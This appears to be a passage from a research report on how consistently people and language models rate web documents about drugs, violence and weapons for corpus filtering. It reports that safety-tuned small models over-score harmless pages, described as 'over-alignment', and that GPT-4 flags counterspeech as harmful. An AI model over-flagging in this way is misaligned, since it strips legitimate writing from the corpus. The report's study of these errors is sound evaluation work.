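| Is it hateful, offensive or neutral? | Tweets | Kappa 0.50 |
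| How radical is it? | Posts on extremism | Kappa 0.50 in French, 0.26 in English |
| How strongly does it call for action? | Posts on extremism | Kappa 0.43 in French, 0.13 in English |

(Alpha and kappa usually come out close together when the labels are simple categories, so a rough comparison is fair.)

The raters, texts and training differed between these studies, which could explain part of the gap. *DisaBench* (2026) is better evidence because the same four people rated the same prompts on several scales. They agreed more on subject matter than on questions of judgment. Alpha was 0.86 for which disability a prompt concerned, 0.63 for how harmful it was, and between 0.43 and 0.56 for measures of severity.

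#### Praise and criticism of drugs

The cannabis tweets in *Online Illicit Drug Distribution in the Thai Language on X* are the closest test of whether raters can tell praise for a drug from criticism of it. Agreement on the positive and negative categories was barely moderate on the paper's scale, where moderate means an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80, even though the researchers had practised on several batches of 200 to 300 tweets and written coding rules together. Agreement was much higher on which tweets came from the media, with an alpha of 0.83.

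The low agreement on neutral tweets is the most worrying result for a training-data rubric, because the documents a developer most wants to protect, such as the news report and the history of methamphetamine, are neutral. But the neutral category also included tweets whose attitude the coders couldn't work out. These have little in common with tweets that express no attitude, so separate labels might have improved agreement.

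*Exploring Substance Use Tweets of Youth in the United States* gives a higher figure, a kappa of 0.80, for three trained students who coded young people's tweets about drugs and also counted antidrug tweets. But the figure covers all the main themes together, and the students coded the tweets until they reached consensus, so it doesn't measure how well strangers would agree about praise and criticism.

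#### Violence, extremism and weapons

Riabi and colleagues' low agreement figures are partly intentional, because they gave two linguists a loose description of the task to see their own interpretations. Both linguists were native French speakers, which may help explain why agreement was lower on the English posts, but those posts were also cruder and more violent.

The scale probably caused some of the disagreement. Its levels include expressing radical views, using propaganda, being associated with a radical group, dehumanising others and calling for action against them. One post can have several of these properties, so a rater has to choose between "associated with a group" and "dehumanising" for a post that is both.

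None of these researchers measured whether raters can tell a report of an attack from praise for it. Two annotators for *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) gave the same answer on 29 of 30 clips (kappa 0.93), but they were judging whether the clips were violent, and footage of a bombing is violent whether a news programme or the bomber's supporters publish it.

The studies give no separate agreement figure for weapons. Agreement might be lower than for drugs, because raters differ on whether owning a weapon is harmful. For example, two raters could agree that a hunting magazine's enthusiastic review promotes a rifle but disagree on whether that means it promotes harm. Rubric writers can prevent this disagreement by naming the harmful act, such as shooting people or evading a background check, before asking raters whether a document endorses it.

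### What 85% agreement can hide

In the 2026 filter audit described earlier, Stranisci and colleagues reported that two students agreed on 85% of their decisions about removing documents, yet kappa was only 0.46. Rearranging the formula for kappa shows how much agreement chance would have produced:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.85 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.72

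As with the two invented raters earlier, chance agreement is high because one answer is much more common than the other. If both students chose removal equally often, chance agreement of 72% means each chose it for about 17% of the 500 sentences, or 83 of them. If they had each chosen it half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

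Lopsided labels therefore lower kappa, but the students also often disagreed about what to remove. Under the same assumption, both would have removed about 46 sentences, and they would have disagreed about another 75. When one student wanted to remove a sentence, the other agreed only about 55% of the time. A developer who reads "85% agreement" would not expect so much disagreement about removals, which are the decisions that change the corpus.

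*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports a more extreme case, in which raters agreed on over 97% of tweets when labeling scams and when labeling adult content, but average kappa was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. Scams were rare and harder to label consistently.

Some researchers avoid the problem with Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. When there are two labels and both raters use them in the same proportions, the chance agreement in AC1 is one minus the chance agreement in kappa. For the two students it would be 28%, and AC1 would be (0.85 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.79. The same decisions can therefore produce a kappa of 0.46 and an AC1 of 0.79, so comparing one study's kappa with another's AC1 is a serious mistake.

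### When a new annotator joined

Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, asked annotators to read news articles and Reddit posts that mentioned one of six conditions, including alcoholism and schizophrenia, and decide whether each text displayed stigma or merely discussed it. This is close to the distinction between Toxic and Topical, though the subject is different.

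The raters were two psychology professors and two doctoral students, all specialising in stigma. Across all rounds, they agreed on 66% of decisions, with an AC1 of 0.40. Converting that to kappa gives only about 0.2.

In the third round, a doctoral student took the place of one of the professors. The first, third and fifth rows of this table come from the paper, and the other two follow from its figures:

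| | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agreed | 62% | 39% |
| Average agreement between two annotators | 74% | 60% |
| The two returning annotators agreed | 68% | 69% |
| Kappa, converted from AC1 | About 0.21 | About 0.16 |
| AC1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Baes and colleagues also introduced a more explicit rule in round 3, but the two returning annotators agreed about as often as before, so the newcomer's lower threshold probably caused the fall in agreement. The new rule did not visibly improve agreement between the returning annotators, who already knew the task, though harder texts in that round could have hidden an improvement.

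The fall in agreement looks large in the first and last rows but small in kappa. In round 2 the annotators seldom found stigma, so much of their agreement was that a text contained none, and such agreement adds little to kappa. Measured by kappa, agreement was already poor before any new annotators joined.

The 66% for all rounds matches the average agreement between pairs of annotators, but the 39% for round 3 counts only texts on which all three agreed, so these two figures shouldn't be compared either. The comparable figure for round 3 is 60%.

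### Grading fiction for mature content

The lowest published figures come from an older study, *Sex, drugs, and violence* (Raimondo and Rudzicz, 2016), which used more than 1,000 excerpts from stories on Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction. Three crowd workers graded each excerpt separately for sex, substance abuse and violence. The four grades were no inappropriate content; mildly suggestive; R-rated; and explicit, graphic or disturbing.

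Kappa was 0.17 for violence, 0.13 for sexual content and 0.01 for substance abuse, which is indistinguishable from chance. Kappa counts a one-grade difference as the same disagreement as a three-grade difference, which is harsh on an ordered scale, but correlations between pairs of raters were also weak, below 0.12 for substance abuse.

Raimondo and Rudzicz asked raters how disturbing the material was, not how it framed its subject, so these results don't show that people are unable to judge framing. A scene in which a character dies miserably of an overdose might get the highest grade, and a cheerful party scene where everyone takes pills might get a lower one. The raters also had to decide what suits children or "a professional setting", and people's ideas about that vary.

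The drug scale also had too few examples above the lowest grade. In the larger part of the data, raters gave 287 such grades for violence but only 90 for substance abuse, three of which were the highest grade. The raters therefore had little chance to develop a shared idea of what each grade meant. A developer could reduce this problem by including many more documents about drugs in a test than a random sample would contain.

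### Where the disagreement comes from

#### Vague boundaries

Raters can agree on what is worse and still give different scores. In *DisaBench*, the four raters' median scores for harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order. Such raters need an example of a document that just qualifies for each score, and more discussion of what harm means probably wouldn't help them.

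*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found a similar pattern in HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 posts. Among 950 disputed posts in the test set, 43% were disputed only over whether they were hateful or offensive. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) likewise describes telling neutral text from extreme text as easier than grading how extreme a text is. Mendu and colleagues' alpha includes Safe pages, so the easier task raises it.

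Even a carefully written rule can be unclear about whether describing stigma counts as stigma. Under Baes and colleagues' protocol, a text describing someone else's stigmatising act counts only if the passage itself displays stigma. But they gave language models a different version, presented as the one the annotators used, under which simply describing such an act is enough. A neutral news report about a landlord who rejects a tenant with schizophrenia gets a "no" under the first version and a "yes" under the second. Reporting of this kind also caused errors for Mendu and colleagues.

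Too many overlapping categories also make labels inconsistent. Annotators for *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) were meant to judge each category separately, but some chose the one that fitted best and ignored the rest. For example, they marked conversations as financial harm but not as non-violent crime. Mendu and colleagues split drugs between illegal activities and self-inflicted harm, so two raters could agree that a page promotes drug use but label it differently.

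#### Documents that do several things

A long document can contain both praise and regret, and raters may give different weight to each. *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts* (2023) shows how to detect this. Its annotators labelled posts about drug use and marked the shortest passage that justified each label. In one disputed post, they had relied on different passages, one supporting "misuse" and the other "not using".

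A developer can use marked passages to see what to fix. If two raters of the methamphetamine memoir mark the same paragraph and disagree about it, the definition of endorsement needs work. If one marks the happy opening chapter and the other marks a final chapter about losing a job, the rubric needs a rule for weighing parts of a document. The Wattpad raters had many chances to disagree in this second way, since excerpts on the main site averaged 931 words.

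#### Intentions that the text doesn't state

Raters agree less when they must guess what someone meant. For *AnimalFarm* (2026), annotators judged whether computer-generated images of animal characters were hateful. They rarely disagreed when an image contained a noose or a slave market. Most disputes were about ambiguous signs, such as a choice of colour or a piece of clothing.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for people judging whether prompts to a chatbot were harmful. The prompts were chosen because a strong guardrail model had got them wrong, so they were harder than average. Many such prompts are a single sentence, such as a request for ways to insult someone, and give no reason for the request.

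People who write web pages often don't state their purpose either. Either a dealer or a chemist with poor judgment could have written the methamphetamine production guide, which is another reason to base a rubric on what a reader could do with a page instead of what its author intended.

#### Knowledge, experience and values

Experts don't always agree on how to label posts about drug use. In *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts*, four experts labelled a first batch of posts, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.46. Crowd workers without the experts' training reached 0.47 on a different set. Two of the experts reached 0.62 on a second batch, but the comparison with the first batch is uncertain because the posts and the number of raters had changed.

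Experts may still be right more often. Daniulaityte and colleagues point out that words such as "wasted" and "faded" sound negative but often describe a high that the writer enjoyed. Two raters who don't know the slang could both wrongly conclude that a tweet using these words criticises drugs.

Personal experience also affects how people read a text. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which people with experience of a text's topic interpreted it differently from graduate students without that experience. Baes and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't directly include the views of people who have lived with mental illness.

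Raters would disagree about some documents even with perfect instructions. A nurse at a needle exchange and a father whose son died of an overdose could both read the harm-reduction leaflet carefully, agree on its facts, and still disagree about whether its calm tone makes injecting seem acceptable.

### Is disagreement a mistake or a finding?

Riabi and colleagues distinguish two approaches to labelling. In the prescriptive approach, researchers write detailed rules, want every rater to apply them in the same way, and treat disagreement as error. In the descriptive approach, they encourage raters to give their own views and study how those views differ.

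There is some good evidence for treating disagreement between raters as error. *Paved with True Intents* collected new human labels for prompts on which a guardrail model had contradicted the original dataset's labels, and 27.5% of the prompts received a different label. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may therefore have been mistakes in the original labels. A developer who treated every disputed label as a legitimate opinion would preserve such mistakes.

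*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which examines slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that annotator disagreement reflects real differences rather than noise. These differences are cultural, political and personal, and they exist even within one community. A majority vote hides them. In *AnimalFarm*, the first two annotators disagreed on 4.0% of the images, and a third settled those cases, labelling about two-thirds of them hateful. The images labelled hateful this way have the same final label as those that the first two annotators agreed were hateful.

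How good a classifier appears to be can also depend on whose labels it is tested against. Riabi and colleagues trained a classifier on French posts labelled by a contractor. It had an F1 of 66 (out of 100) against the contractor's labels and 53 against a majority vote.

How a training-data rubric should handle disagreement between raters depends on the property being scored. Disagreement about operational detail usually means a rater made a mistake, because a page either gives quantities and an order of steps or it doesn't. Raters can settle most of these disputes by pointing to the passage, although they may still argue about how usable the steps are. Disagreement about whether a page endorses what it describes is more likely to reflect the raters' values, so if they are forced to agree, the score may only reflect who argued harder.

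To help distinguish inconsistent rating from differing standards, researchers could give each rater some of the same documents again a few weeks later, without the earlier scores. If raters often contradict themselves, the instructions are unclear or the raters are careless. If each rater is consistent but they differ from one another, they have different standards. The new annotator in the stigma study may have had a different standard or may have consistently misread the rule. Asking the annotator to explain their decisions on a few texts would show which.

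Developers can record disagreement between raters by storing every rater's score instead of only the winning label. They can then handle split votes differently from unanimous ones. For example, they might rewrite documents that all raters consider promotional and leave the disputed ones as they are, since a needless rewrite can lose facts.

### Testing raters with matched texts

Ordinary web pages make it hard to tell whether raters are judging framing, because pages that promote methamphetamine also tend to differ from pages that warn about it in their wording, facts and type of site. Two raters could agree well by reacting to any of these differences. The matched texts proposed earlier for training models would solve this problem for raters too.

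Researchers could start with 30 short sets of facts, ten each about drugs, violence and weapons. For each set, a writer would produce a neutral text and five variations of about the same length. Raters would score every text on separate scales for framing, endorsement and operational detail. If they can tell these properties apart, each change should affect only the scores it is meant to affect:

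| Change to the neutral text | Framing | Endorsement | Operational detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add criticism of the act | Becomes criticism | No change | No change |
| Add the writer's admiration | Becomes promotion | Rises | No change |
| Quote someone else's admiration | Stays neutral | No change | No change |
| Add usable steps | Stays neutral | No change | Rises |
| Replace the drug's or weapon's name with a neutral term | Stays neutral | No change | No change |

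The third row tests whether raters distinguish using a statement from mentioning it. In this row, a reporter quotes someone saying the same admiring sentences, so a rater who reacts only to the sentences will give the second and third variations the same score. The fourth row needs real instructions, but they can be for something fairly harmless, such as rolling a cannabis cigarette or loading a musket.

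Baes and colleagues always showed their annotators the name of the mental-health condition, and they recommend repeating some of the work with the name hidden to find out how much it influenced the answers. The last row follows this suggestion. If raters find a text less admiring when "heroin" is replaced with "the substance", they are reacting partly to the subject.

Each rater should read only one version from each set, because someone who sees two will quickly guess the purpose of the test. Six versions therefore require six groups of raters. With six people per group, 36 raters each read 30 texts, and every text gets six sets of scores. Every group should have the same mix of backgrounds, for example two people who work in harm reduction or have used drugs, two journalists or editors, and two people with no special knowledge. Otherwise, a difference in scores between versions might reflect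 a difference between groups.

The researchers should report agreement separately for each scale and each subject, along with how much the scores changed between versions of a document. Raters who react only to the subject may agree perfectly, but their scores won't change when the writer's admiration is removed. If the scores change as they should but the raters disagree about the exact number, the raters can recognise framing and need clearer boundaries between scores.

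Baes and colleagues have already written material of this kind. They made pairs of short examples, one with stigma and one without, generally by negating or reframing a sentence from an established psychological questionnaire. They used the pairs to prompt language models, but not to test whether people agree.

Matched texts can't show how a writer frames a subject by choosing which facts to mention, because the facts are the same in every version. The admiring memoir may be misleading mainly because its author leaves out the friends who died. Matched texts would also be shorter and clearer than most web pages, so raters would probably agree on them more than they would in practice. The same raters should therefore score a second set of real pages on the same scales, including long pages that mix quotation, criticism and advice.

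## Can language models do this rating in place of people?

Rating C4's 365 million documents at one document a minute would take one person about 3,000 working years, so developers have to leave nearly all the rating to models, even if people judge framing better. This can work if the models respond to the writer's attitude, but they may respond only to alarming words that the writer quotes.

### Quoting a harmful claim in order to reject it

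*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on counterspeech, which is writing that answers hateful or false claims. A post that calls a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" uses the claim, while a reply that says this is inaccurate only mentions it. This appears to be the first study to directly measure errors in telling use from mention in counterspeech, although HateCheck, a 2021 test of hate-speech detectors, included some counterspeech.

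The researchers collected 1,826 pairs, each with a harmful statement and a reply to it. The longest run of words shared by a reply and its statement averaged 3.4 words. The researchers asked models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it and, as a separate task, whether the text was hate speech or misinformation.

| Model and type of text | Replies mistaken for use | Harmful statements mistaken for mention | Replies flagged as harmful | Harmful statements not flagged |
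|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hate speech | 6.8% | 20.0% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4, hate speech | 20.0% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, misinformation | 8.1% | 49.8% | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4, misinformation | 23.4% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but it still mistook at least a fifth of the replies for the kind of statement they were answering. It also wrongly flagged about one reply in ten as harmful, an error that would lead a developer to discard useful documents. GPT-4 was more likely to flag replies that it had mistaken for use (15.8%) than those that it had recognised as mention (4.5%).

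The subject also affected the results. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of replies to attacks on Jewish people but only 0.8% of replies to attacks on migrants. Among replies to misinformation, models made fewer mistakes on those that bluntly called the claim fake or a lie than on those that calmly explained how mRNA vaccines work. This suggests that models may also misjudge neutral documents such as the news report about methamphetamine, because reporters seldom denounce the people they quote.

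Quotation marks didn't help either. GPT-4 flagged 25.0% of the misinformation replies that contained them and 9.8% of those that didn't. The researchers suggest this is because people quote the most severe language word for word. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 20 replies with quotation marks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

#### Teaching the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues then expanded GPT-4's prompt with a definition of use and mention, a statement that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful, worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. The share of replies wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The share of harmful statements GPT-4 caught also fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6% for hate speech and from 92.0% to 89.6% for misinformation.

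The hate-speech figures are consistent with a fall from 23 errors to 4, so another sample might show a smaller improvement. But the improvement appeared for both kinds of text, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar pattern. Such an instruction would be easy to add to any rubric.

It might help less with web pages. The prompt written by Mendu and colleagues already includes similar instructions, and it still produces errors on pages that report violence or hatred. Those pages are longer than the replies in this test, and they aren't written to argue with anyone. People can also abuse a lenient rater by presenting harmful content as counterspeech, as Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge.

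#### Tests on newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, and nobody appears to have published the same test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, for which Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in the Latin alphabet. In 72 pairs, both sentences contain the same slur against a woman, but one is labelled misogynistic and the other condemns the slur. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly, but got both sentences right in only 82% of the pairs.

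A leading language model got every answer right. This is encouraging, but the test sentences came from templates, and Yadav and Bhardwaj call the result an "author-model ceiling". They supply separate software for testing models independently.

In their main example, the sentence labelled misogynistic translates as "She was called", followed by the slur, and the one labelled acceptable says that calling a woman this is wrong. At least in English, the first sounds like a report of what someone else said. A model can therefore get a perfect score by detecting condemnation, and a developer who relied on that model might filter out neutral reports of abuse.

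Other recent work treats quotation as a known source of error. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, lists denouncements that quote hate as one category of false alarm. It also has a category for hateful comments that a service mistakes for counterspeech. *xList-Hate* (2026) replaces a single hate-speech label with a checklist, and one of its questions is whether the speaker endorses the hateful message or is quoting, condemning or analysing it. With a separate answer to each question, a developer can at least see whether a rater misread the framing or something else.

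### One prompt on four models

A rubric's accuracy also depends on which model applies it. Mendu and colleagues tuned their Topical and Toxic prompt on GPT-4o, then ran it on three other models. These are the results for Toxic pages in their set of 491:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
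| DeepSeek R1, distilled | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

(A distilled model is a smaller one trained on a larger model's output.)

Recall fell much further than precision. A developer who filtered with Gemma would leave 77% of the Toxic pages in the corpus, even though most of the pages Gemma flagged were Toxic. The distilled DeepSeek model found only a handful of the Toxic pages. It may have done so badly because it often failed to return its labels in the required format, but Mendu and colleagues don't say whether it did.

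They reasonably blame the poor results on having tuned the prompt for GPT-4o. They don't report tuning a version for any other model, so the table can't show how well Gemini or Gemma could do with its own prompt. It does show that a developer who uses a published prompt with a different model can't count on the published accuracy. Anyone who changes the model has to test the rubric again, including when a company replaces an old version with a new one.

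Today's best models would probably follow the prompt better than these did, but running them on hundreds of millions of pages is expensive.

### Robotic sunglasses and Christmas worksheets

When Maini and colleagues were choosing a model to apply their 0 to 5 safety scale, they found that two small Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to text that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0.

One article, for example, is about a student who built sunglasses with a motor that lowers a shade in bright light. It opens with a joke about the Earth ending in a "merciful ball of fire" and describes the sun as a glowing ball that sends out radiation. Llama 3.1 8B gave it a 4, citing a suggestion of self-harm and possible exposure to radiation. GPT-4o rated it safe. Pages that scored 4 were turned into refusal dialogues, so this article would have become one too.

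In other examples, the smaller Llama model gave a 3 to an article about rainfall forecasts, citing "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity", and a small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing illegal activity. None of these pages has a dangerous subject, so the models weren't responding reliably even to subject matter.

Maini and colleagues blame the over-scoring on "over-alignment", meaning that safety training had made the Llama models too cautious. Their setup may also have contributed. The Llama models got the required output format wrong about 25% of the time, so the researchers wrote the start of each answer for them in that format. As a result, the models couldn't reason before answering, apart from the brief reason given with the score. Gligorić and colleagues got their best results when the model reasoned first, but neither group tested whether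 reasoning would fix over-scoring.

Training examples can also teach a guardrail model to react to subjects. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) describes generating pairs of similar prompts, such as one asking how to make a bomb and one asking how to make a cake. The pair keeps the model from treating "make" as a sign of danger, but the model can still learn to treat "bomb" as one because the two prompts differ in subject. Pairing a request for the history of a bombing with a request for the bomb's design would teach something closer to framing.

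#### A measure that rewards over-scoring

Maini and colleagues compared their candidate raters by F1, averaged over the six scores, and by recall. Here are four of them, including the combination they adopted, which takes the higher of two scores:

| Rater | F1 over six scores | Recall, pages scored 1 or more | Recall, pages scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
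| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Small classifier | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Qwen and small classifier combined | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Llama has the best recall for pages scored 3 or more, but high recall alone doesn't make a rater accurate. A program that gave every page a 5 would have perfect recall. The researchers didn't publish precision, so we can't tell how many harmless pages each rater flagged. They acknowledge that the combined rater scores some pages too high when they deserve a 0. A developer who wants to preserve good writing about drugs or violence would probably choose differently.

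### How long pages lose their framing

A rater can't judge framing if truncation removes the passage that shows it. Truncation means reading a page only up to a fixed limit. HarmFormer, for example, has a limit of 1,024 tokens, which a long report can easily exceed. If the methamphetamine memoir ended with a chapter of regret, a truncating rater would read only the happy opening. It would also pass a page that began with harmless history and ended with a recipe.

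Text beyond a short limit seems to matter. When Mendu and colleagues doubled their classifier's limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens, its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.85.

The usual alternative is to score each chunk of a page and keep the worst score, but splitting the page can separate a quotation from the explanation around it. Mendu and colleagues used chunks of 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, for Google's Perspective API, so a quotation from a speech could fill a whole chunk. Even a perfect rater would have to score that chunk as promotion, because nothing in it shows that the text is a quotation.

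Worst-chunk scoring also penalises length. If a rater wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless page of n chunks is:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, a page of 20 chunks has an 18% chance of a false alarm, and a page of 100 chunks has a 63% chance. Mistakes on the same page tend to cluster, so the true chances would be lower, but a thorough history still has more chances to be wrongly flagged than a short advertisement. Maini and colleagues take their small classifier's highest score over all chunks, then use the higher of that score and Qwen's, which gives each page further chances to be wrongly flagged.

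A well-chosen threshold limits false positives. Perspective's precision was 0.80 with a threshold that Mendu and colleagues had tuned on other pages, but it would probably be lower in a real corpus, where Toxic pages are much rarer.

Worst-chunk scoring still suits operational detail. To score endorsement, a developer could have the model read the whole page, or could attach the title and a short summary to every chunk. The summary would have to describe who is speaking and why, and it would add to the cost. None of these researchers tested that approach.

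### Checking one model against another

Another weakness of the recall figures for Maini and colleagues' raters is that the test treats GPT-4o-mini's answers as correct, so a rater scores well by agreeing with GPT-4o-mini even when GPT-4o-mini is wrong. The researchers had some human scores when they noticed Llama's false alarms, but the published comparison doesn't use them.

Suppose a small classifier matches a reference model on 90% of pages, and the reference model matches people on 85%. With only two labels, the classifier could match people on anywhere from 75% to 95% of pages, depending on whether it makes new mistakes or corrects the reference model's mistakes when the two disagree. The higher figure is unlikely if the classifier was trained on the reference model's labels, because it will tend to learn the same mistakes, as HarmFormer did, and a test against those labels will count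 those mistakes as correct.

This kind of test also favours raters that share the reference model's definitions. The guardrail model Llama Guard 3 found only 26% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini scored 3 or more, and Maini and colleagues conclude that existing filters perform very poorly. But Llama Guard has its own list of harms, while GPT-4o-mini used a rubric that gives a 3 for brief mentions of crimes or weapons. Some of the pages counted as misses may have been news reports that Llama Guard was right to pass.

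Yadav and Bhardwaj describe their language model's perfect score as independent validation of their labels. But the name "author model" suggests that the model may have helped write the test. If so, the agreement is not independent, and it can't reveal mistakes that the model and the researchers share, such as treating a report of a slur as a use of it.

Alibaba's researchers handled the problem better when they labelled data for Qwen3Guard. They had several Qwen models vote on each label and checked the results against a set labelled by people, getting an F1 above 0.9. The check covers safety labels for chatbot prompts and answers, so it doesn't show whether the models recognise framing in a web page. A developer could run the same kind of check on a few hundred pages about drugs, violence and weapons, provided that people labelled the pages without first seeing the model's labels.

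### Labels for borderline cases

Recent guardrail models often have a third label for cases that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that labels such cases "needs caution" and has two variants, a defensive one that counts them as unsafe and a permissive one that counts them as safe.

Qwen3Guard's equivalent label, "controversial", is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy applied. To create it, the researchers split their training data in half. On each half they trained a strict model and a loose one, by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and used both to label the other half. Wherever the strict and loose models disagreed, the label became "controversial". (The report contradicts itself about which proportion makes a model stricter.)

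How a developer treats these cases can matter more than which model they choose. These are F1 scores, out of 100, for the largest Qwen3Guard model on three sets of prompts:

| Test set | Controversial counted as unsafe | Controversial counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

The same model's score rises or falls by 12 to 15 points depending on how its middle label is counted, because the people who built the test sets used different thresholds. Differing thresholds may also explain some of the low agreement between guardrail models described earlier. The model's reported average of 90.0 uses whichever setting did better on each test, an advantage that a developer filtering a new corpus wouldn't have.

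In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) labelled examples "Borderline" when one model gave inconsistent answers about them. They collected 1.9 million labelled prompts and responses and had a language model, GLM-5.1, label them again. If the new label matched the original, they kept the example. If not, the model labelled it three more times. Human experts checked the new label if all three answers agreed, and the example became Borderline if they differed.

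Borderline examples make up 5.5% of the final data (44,763 of 811,897). The researchers aimed for about 5% when they balanced the dataset, so the figure isn't a natural rate of disagreement.

The "borderline" label also shows only that GLM-5.1 voted inconsistently, which may have little to do with whether people would disagree. Suppose the original label for the harm-reduction leaflet was "unsafe" and GLM-5.1 agreed. The leaflet would go into the training data as unsafe rather than borderline, without a second vote or a human check. This would happen even if both labels were wrong, and even though nurses and parents might disagree about the leaflet.

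Liu and colleagues also had the model label intent before safety. This raised average F1 from 0.855 to 0.863 on prompts but only from 0.847 to 0.848 on responses, which are more like documents. Their intent labels are "normal", "risky" and "attack", which don't distinguish a writer who reports a harm from one who admires it.

For a training corpus, a borderline label is most useful if the developer keeps it separate instead of treating borderline pages on every subject as safe or unsafe. Borderline pages about weapon-building could go to a human expert or stay out of the corpus, while those about safer drug use could stay in unless a closer reading found dangerous advice. This wouldn't catch pages that the model confidently mislabels as safe or unsafe, so people would also need to check a random sample of pages with each of those labels.
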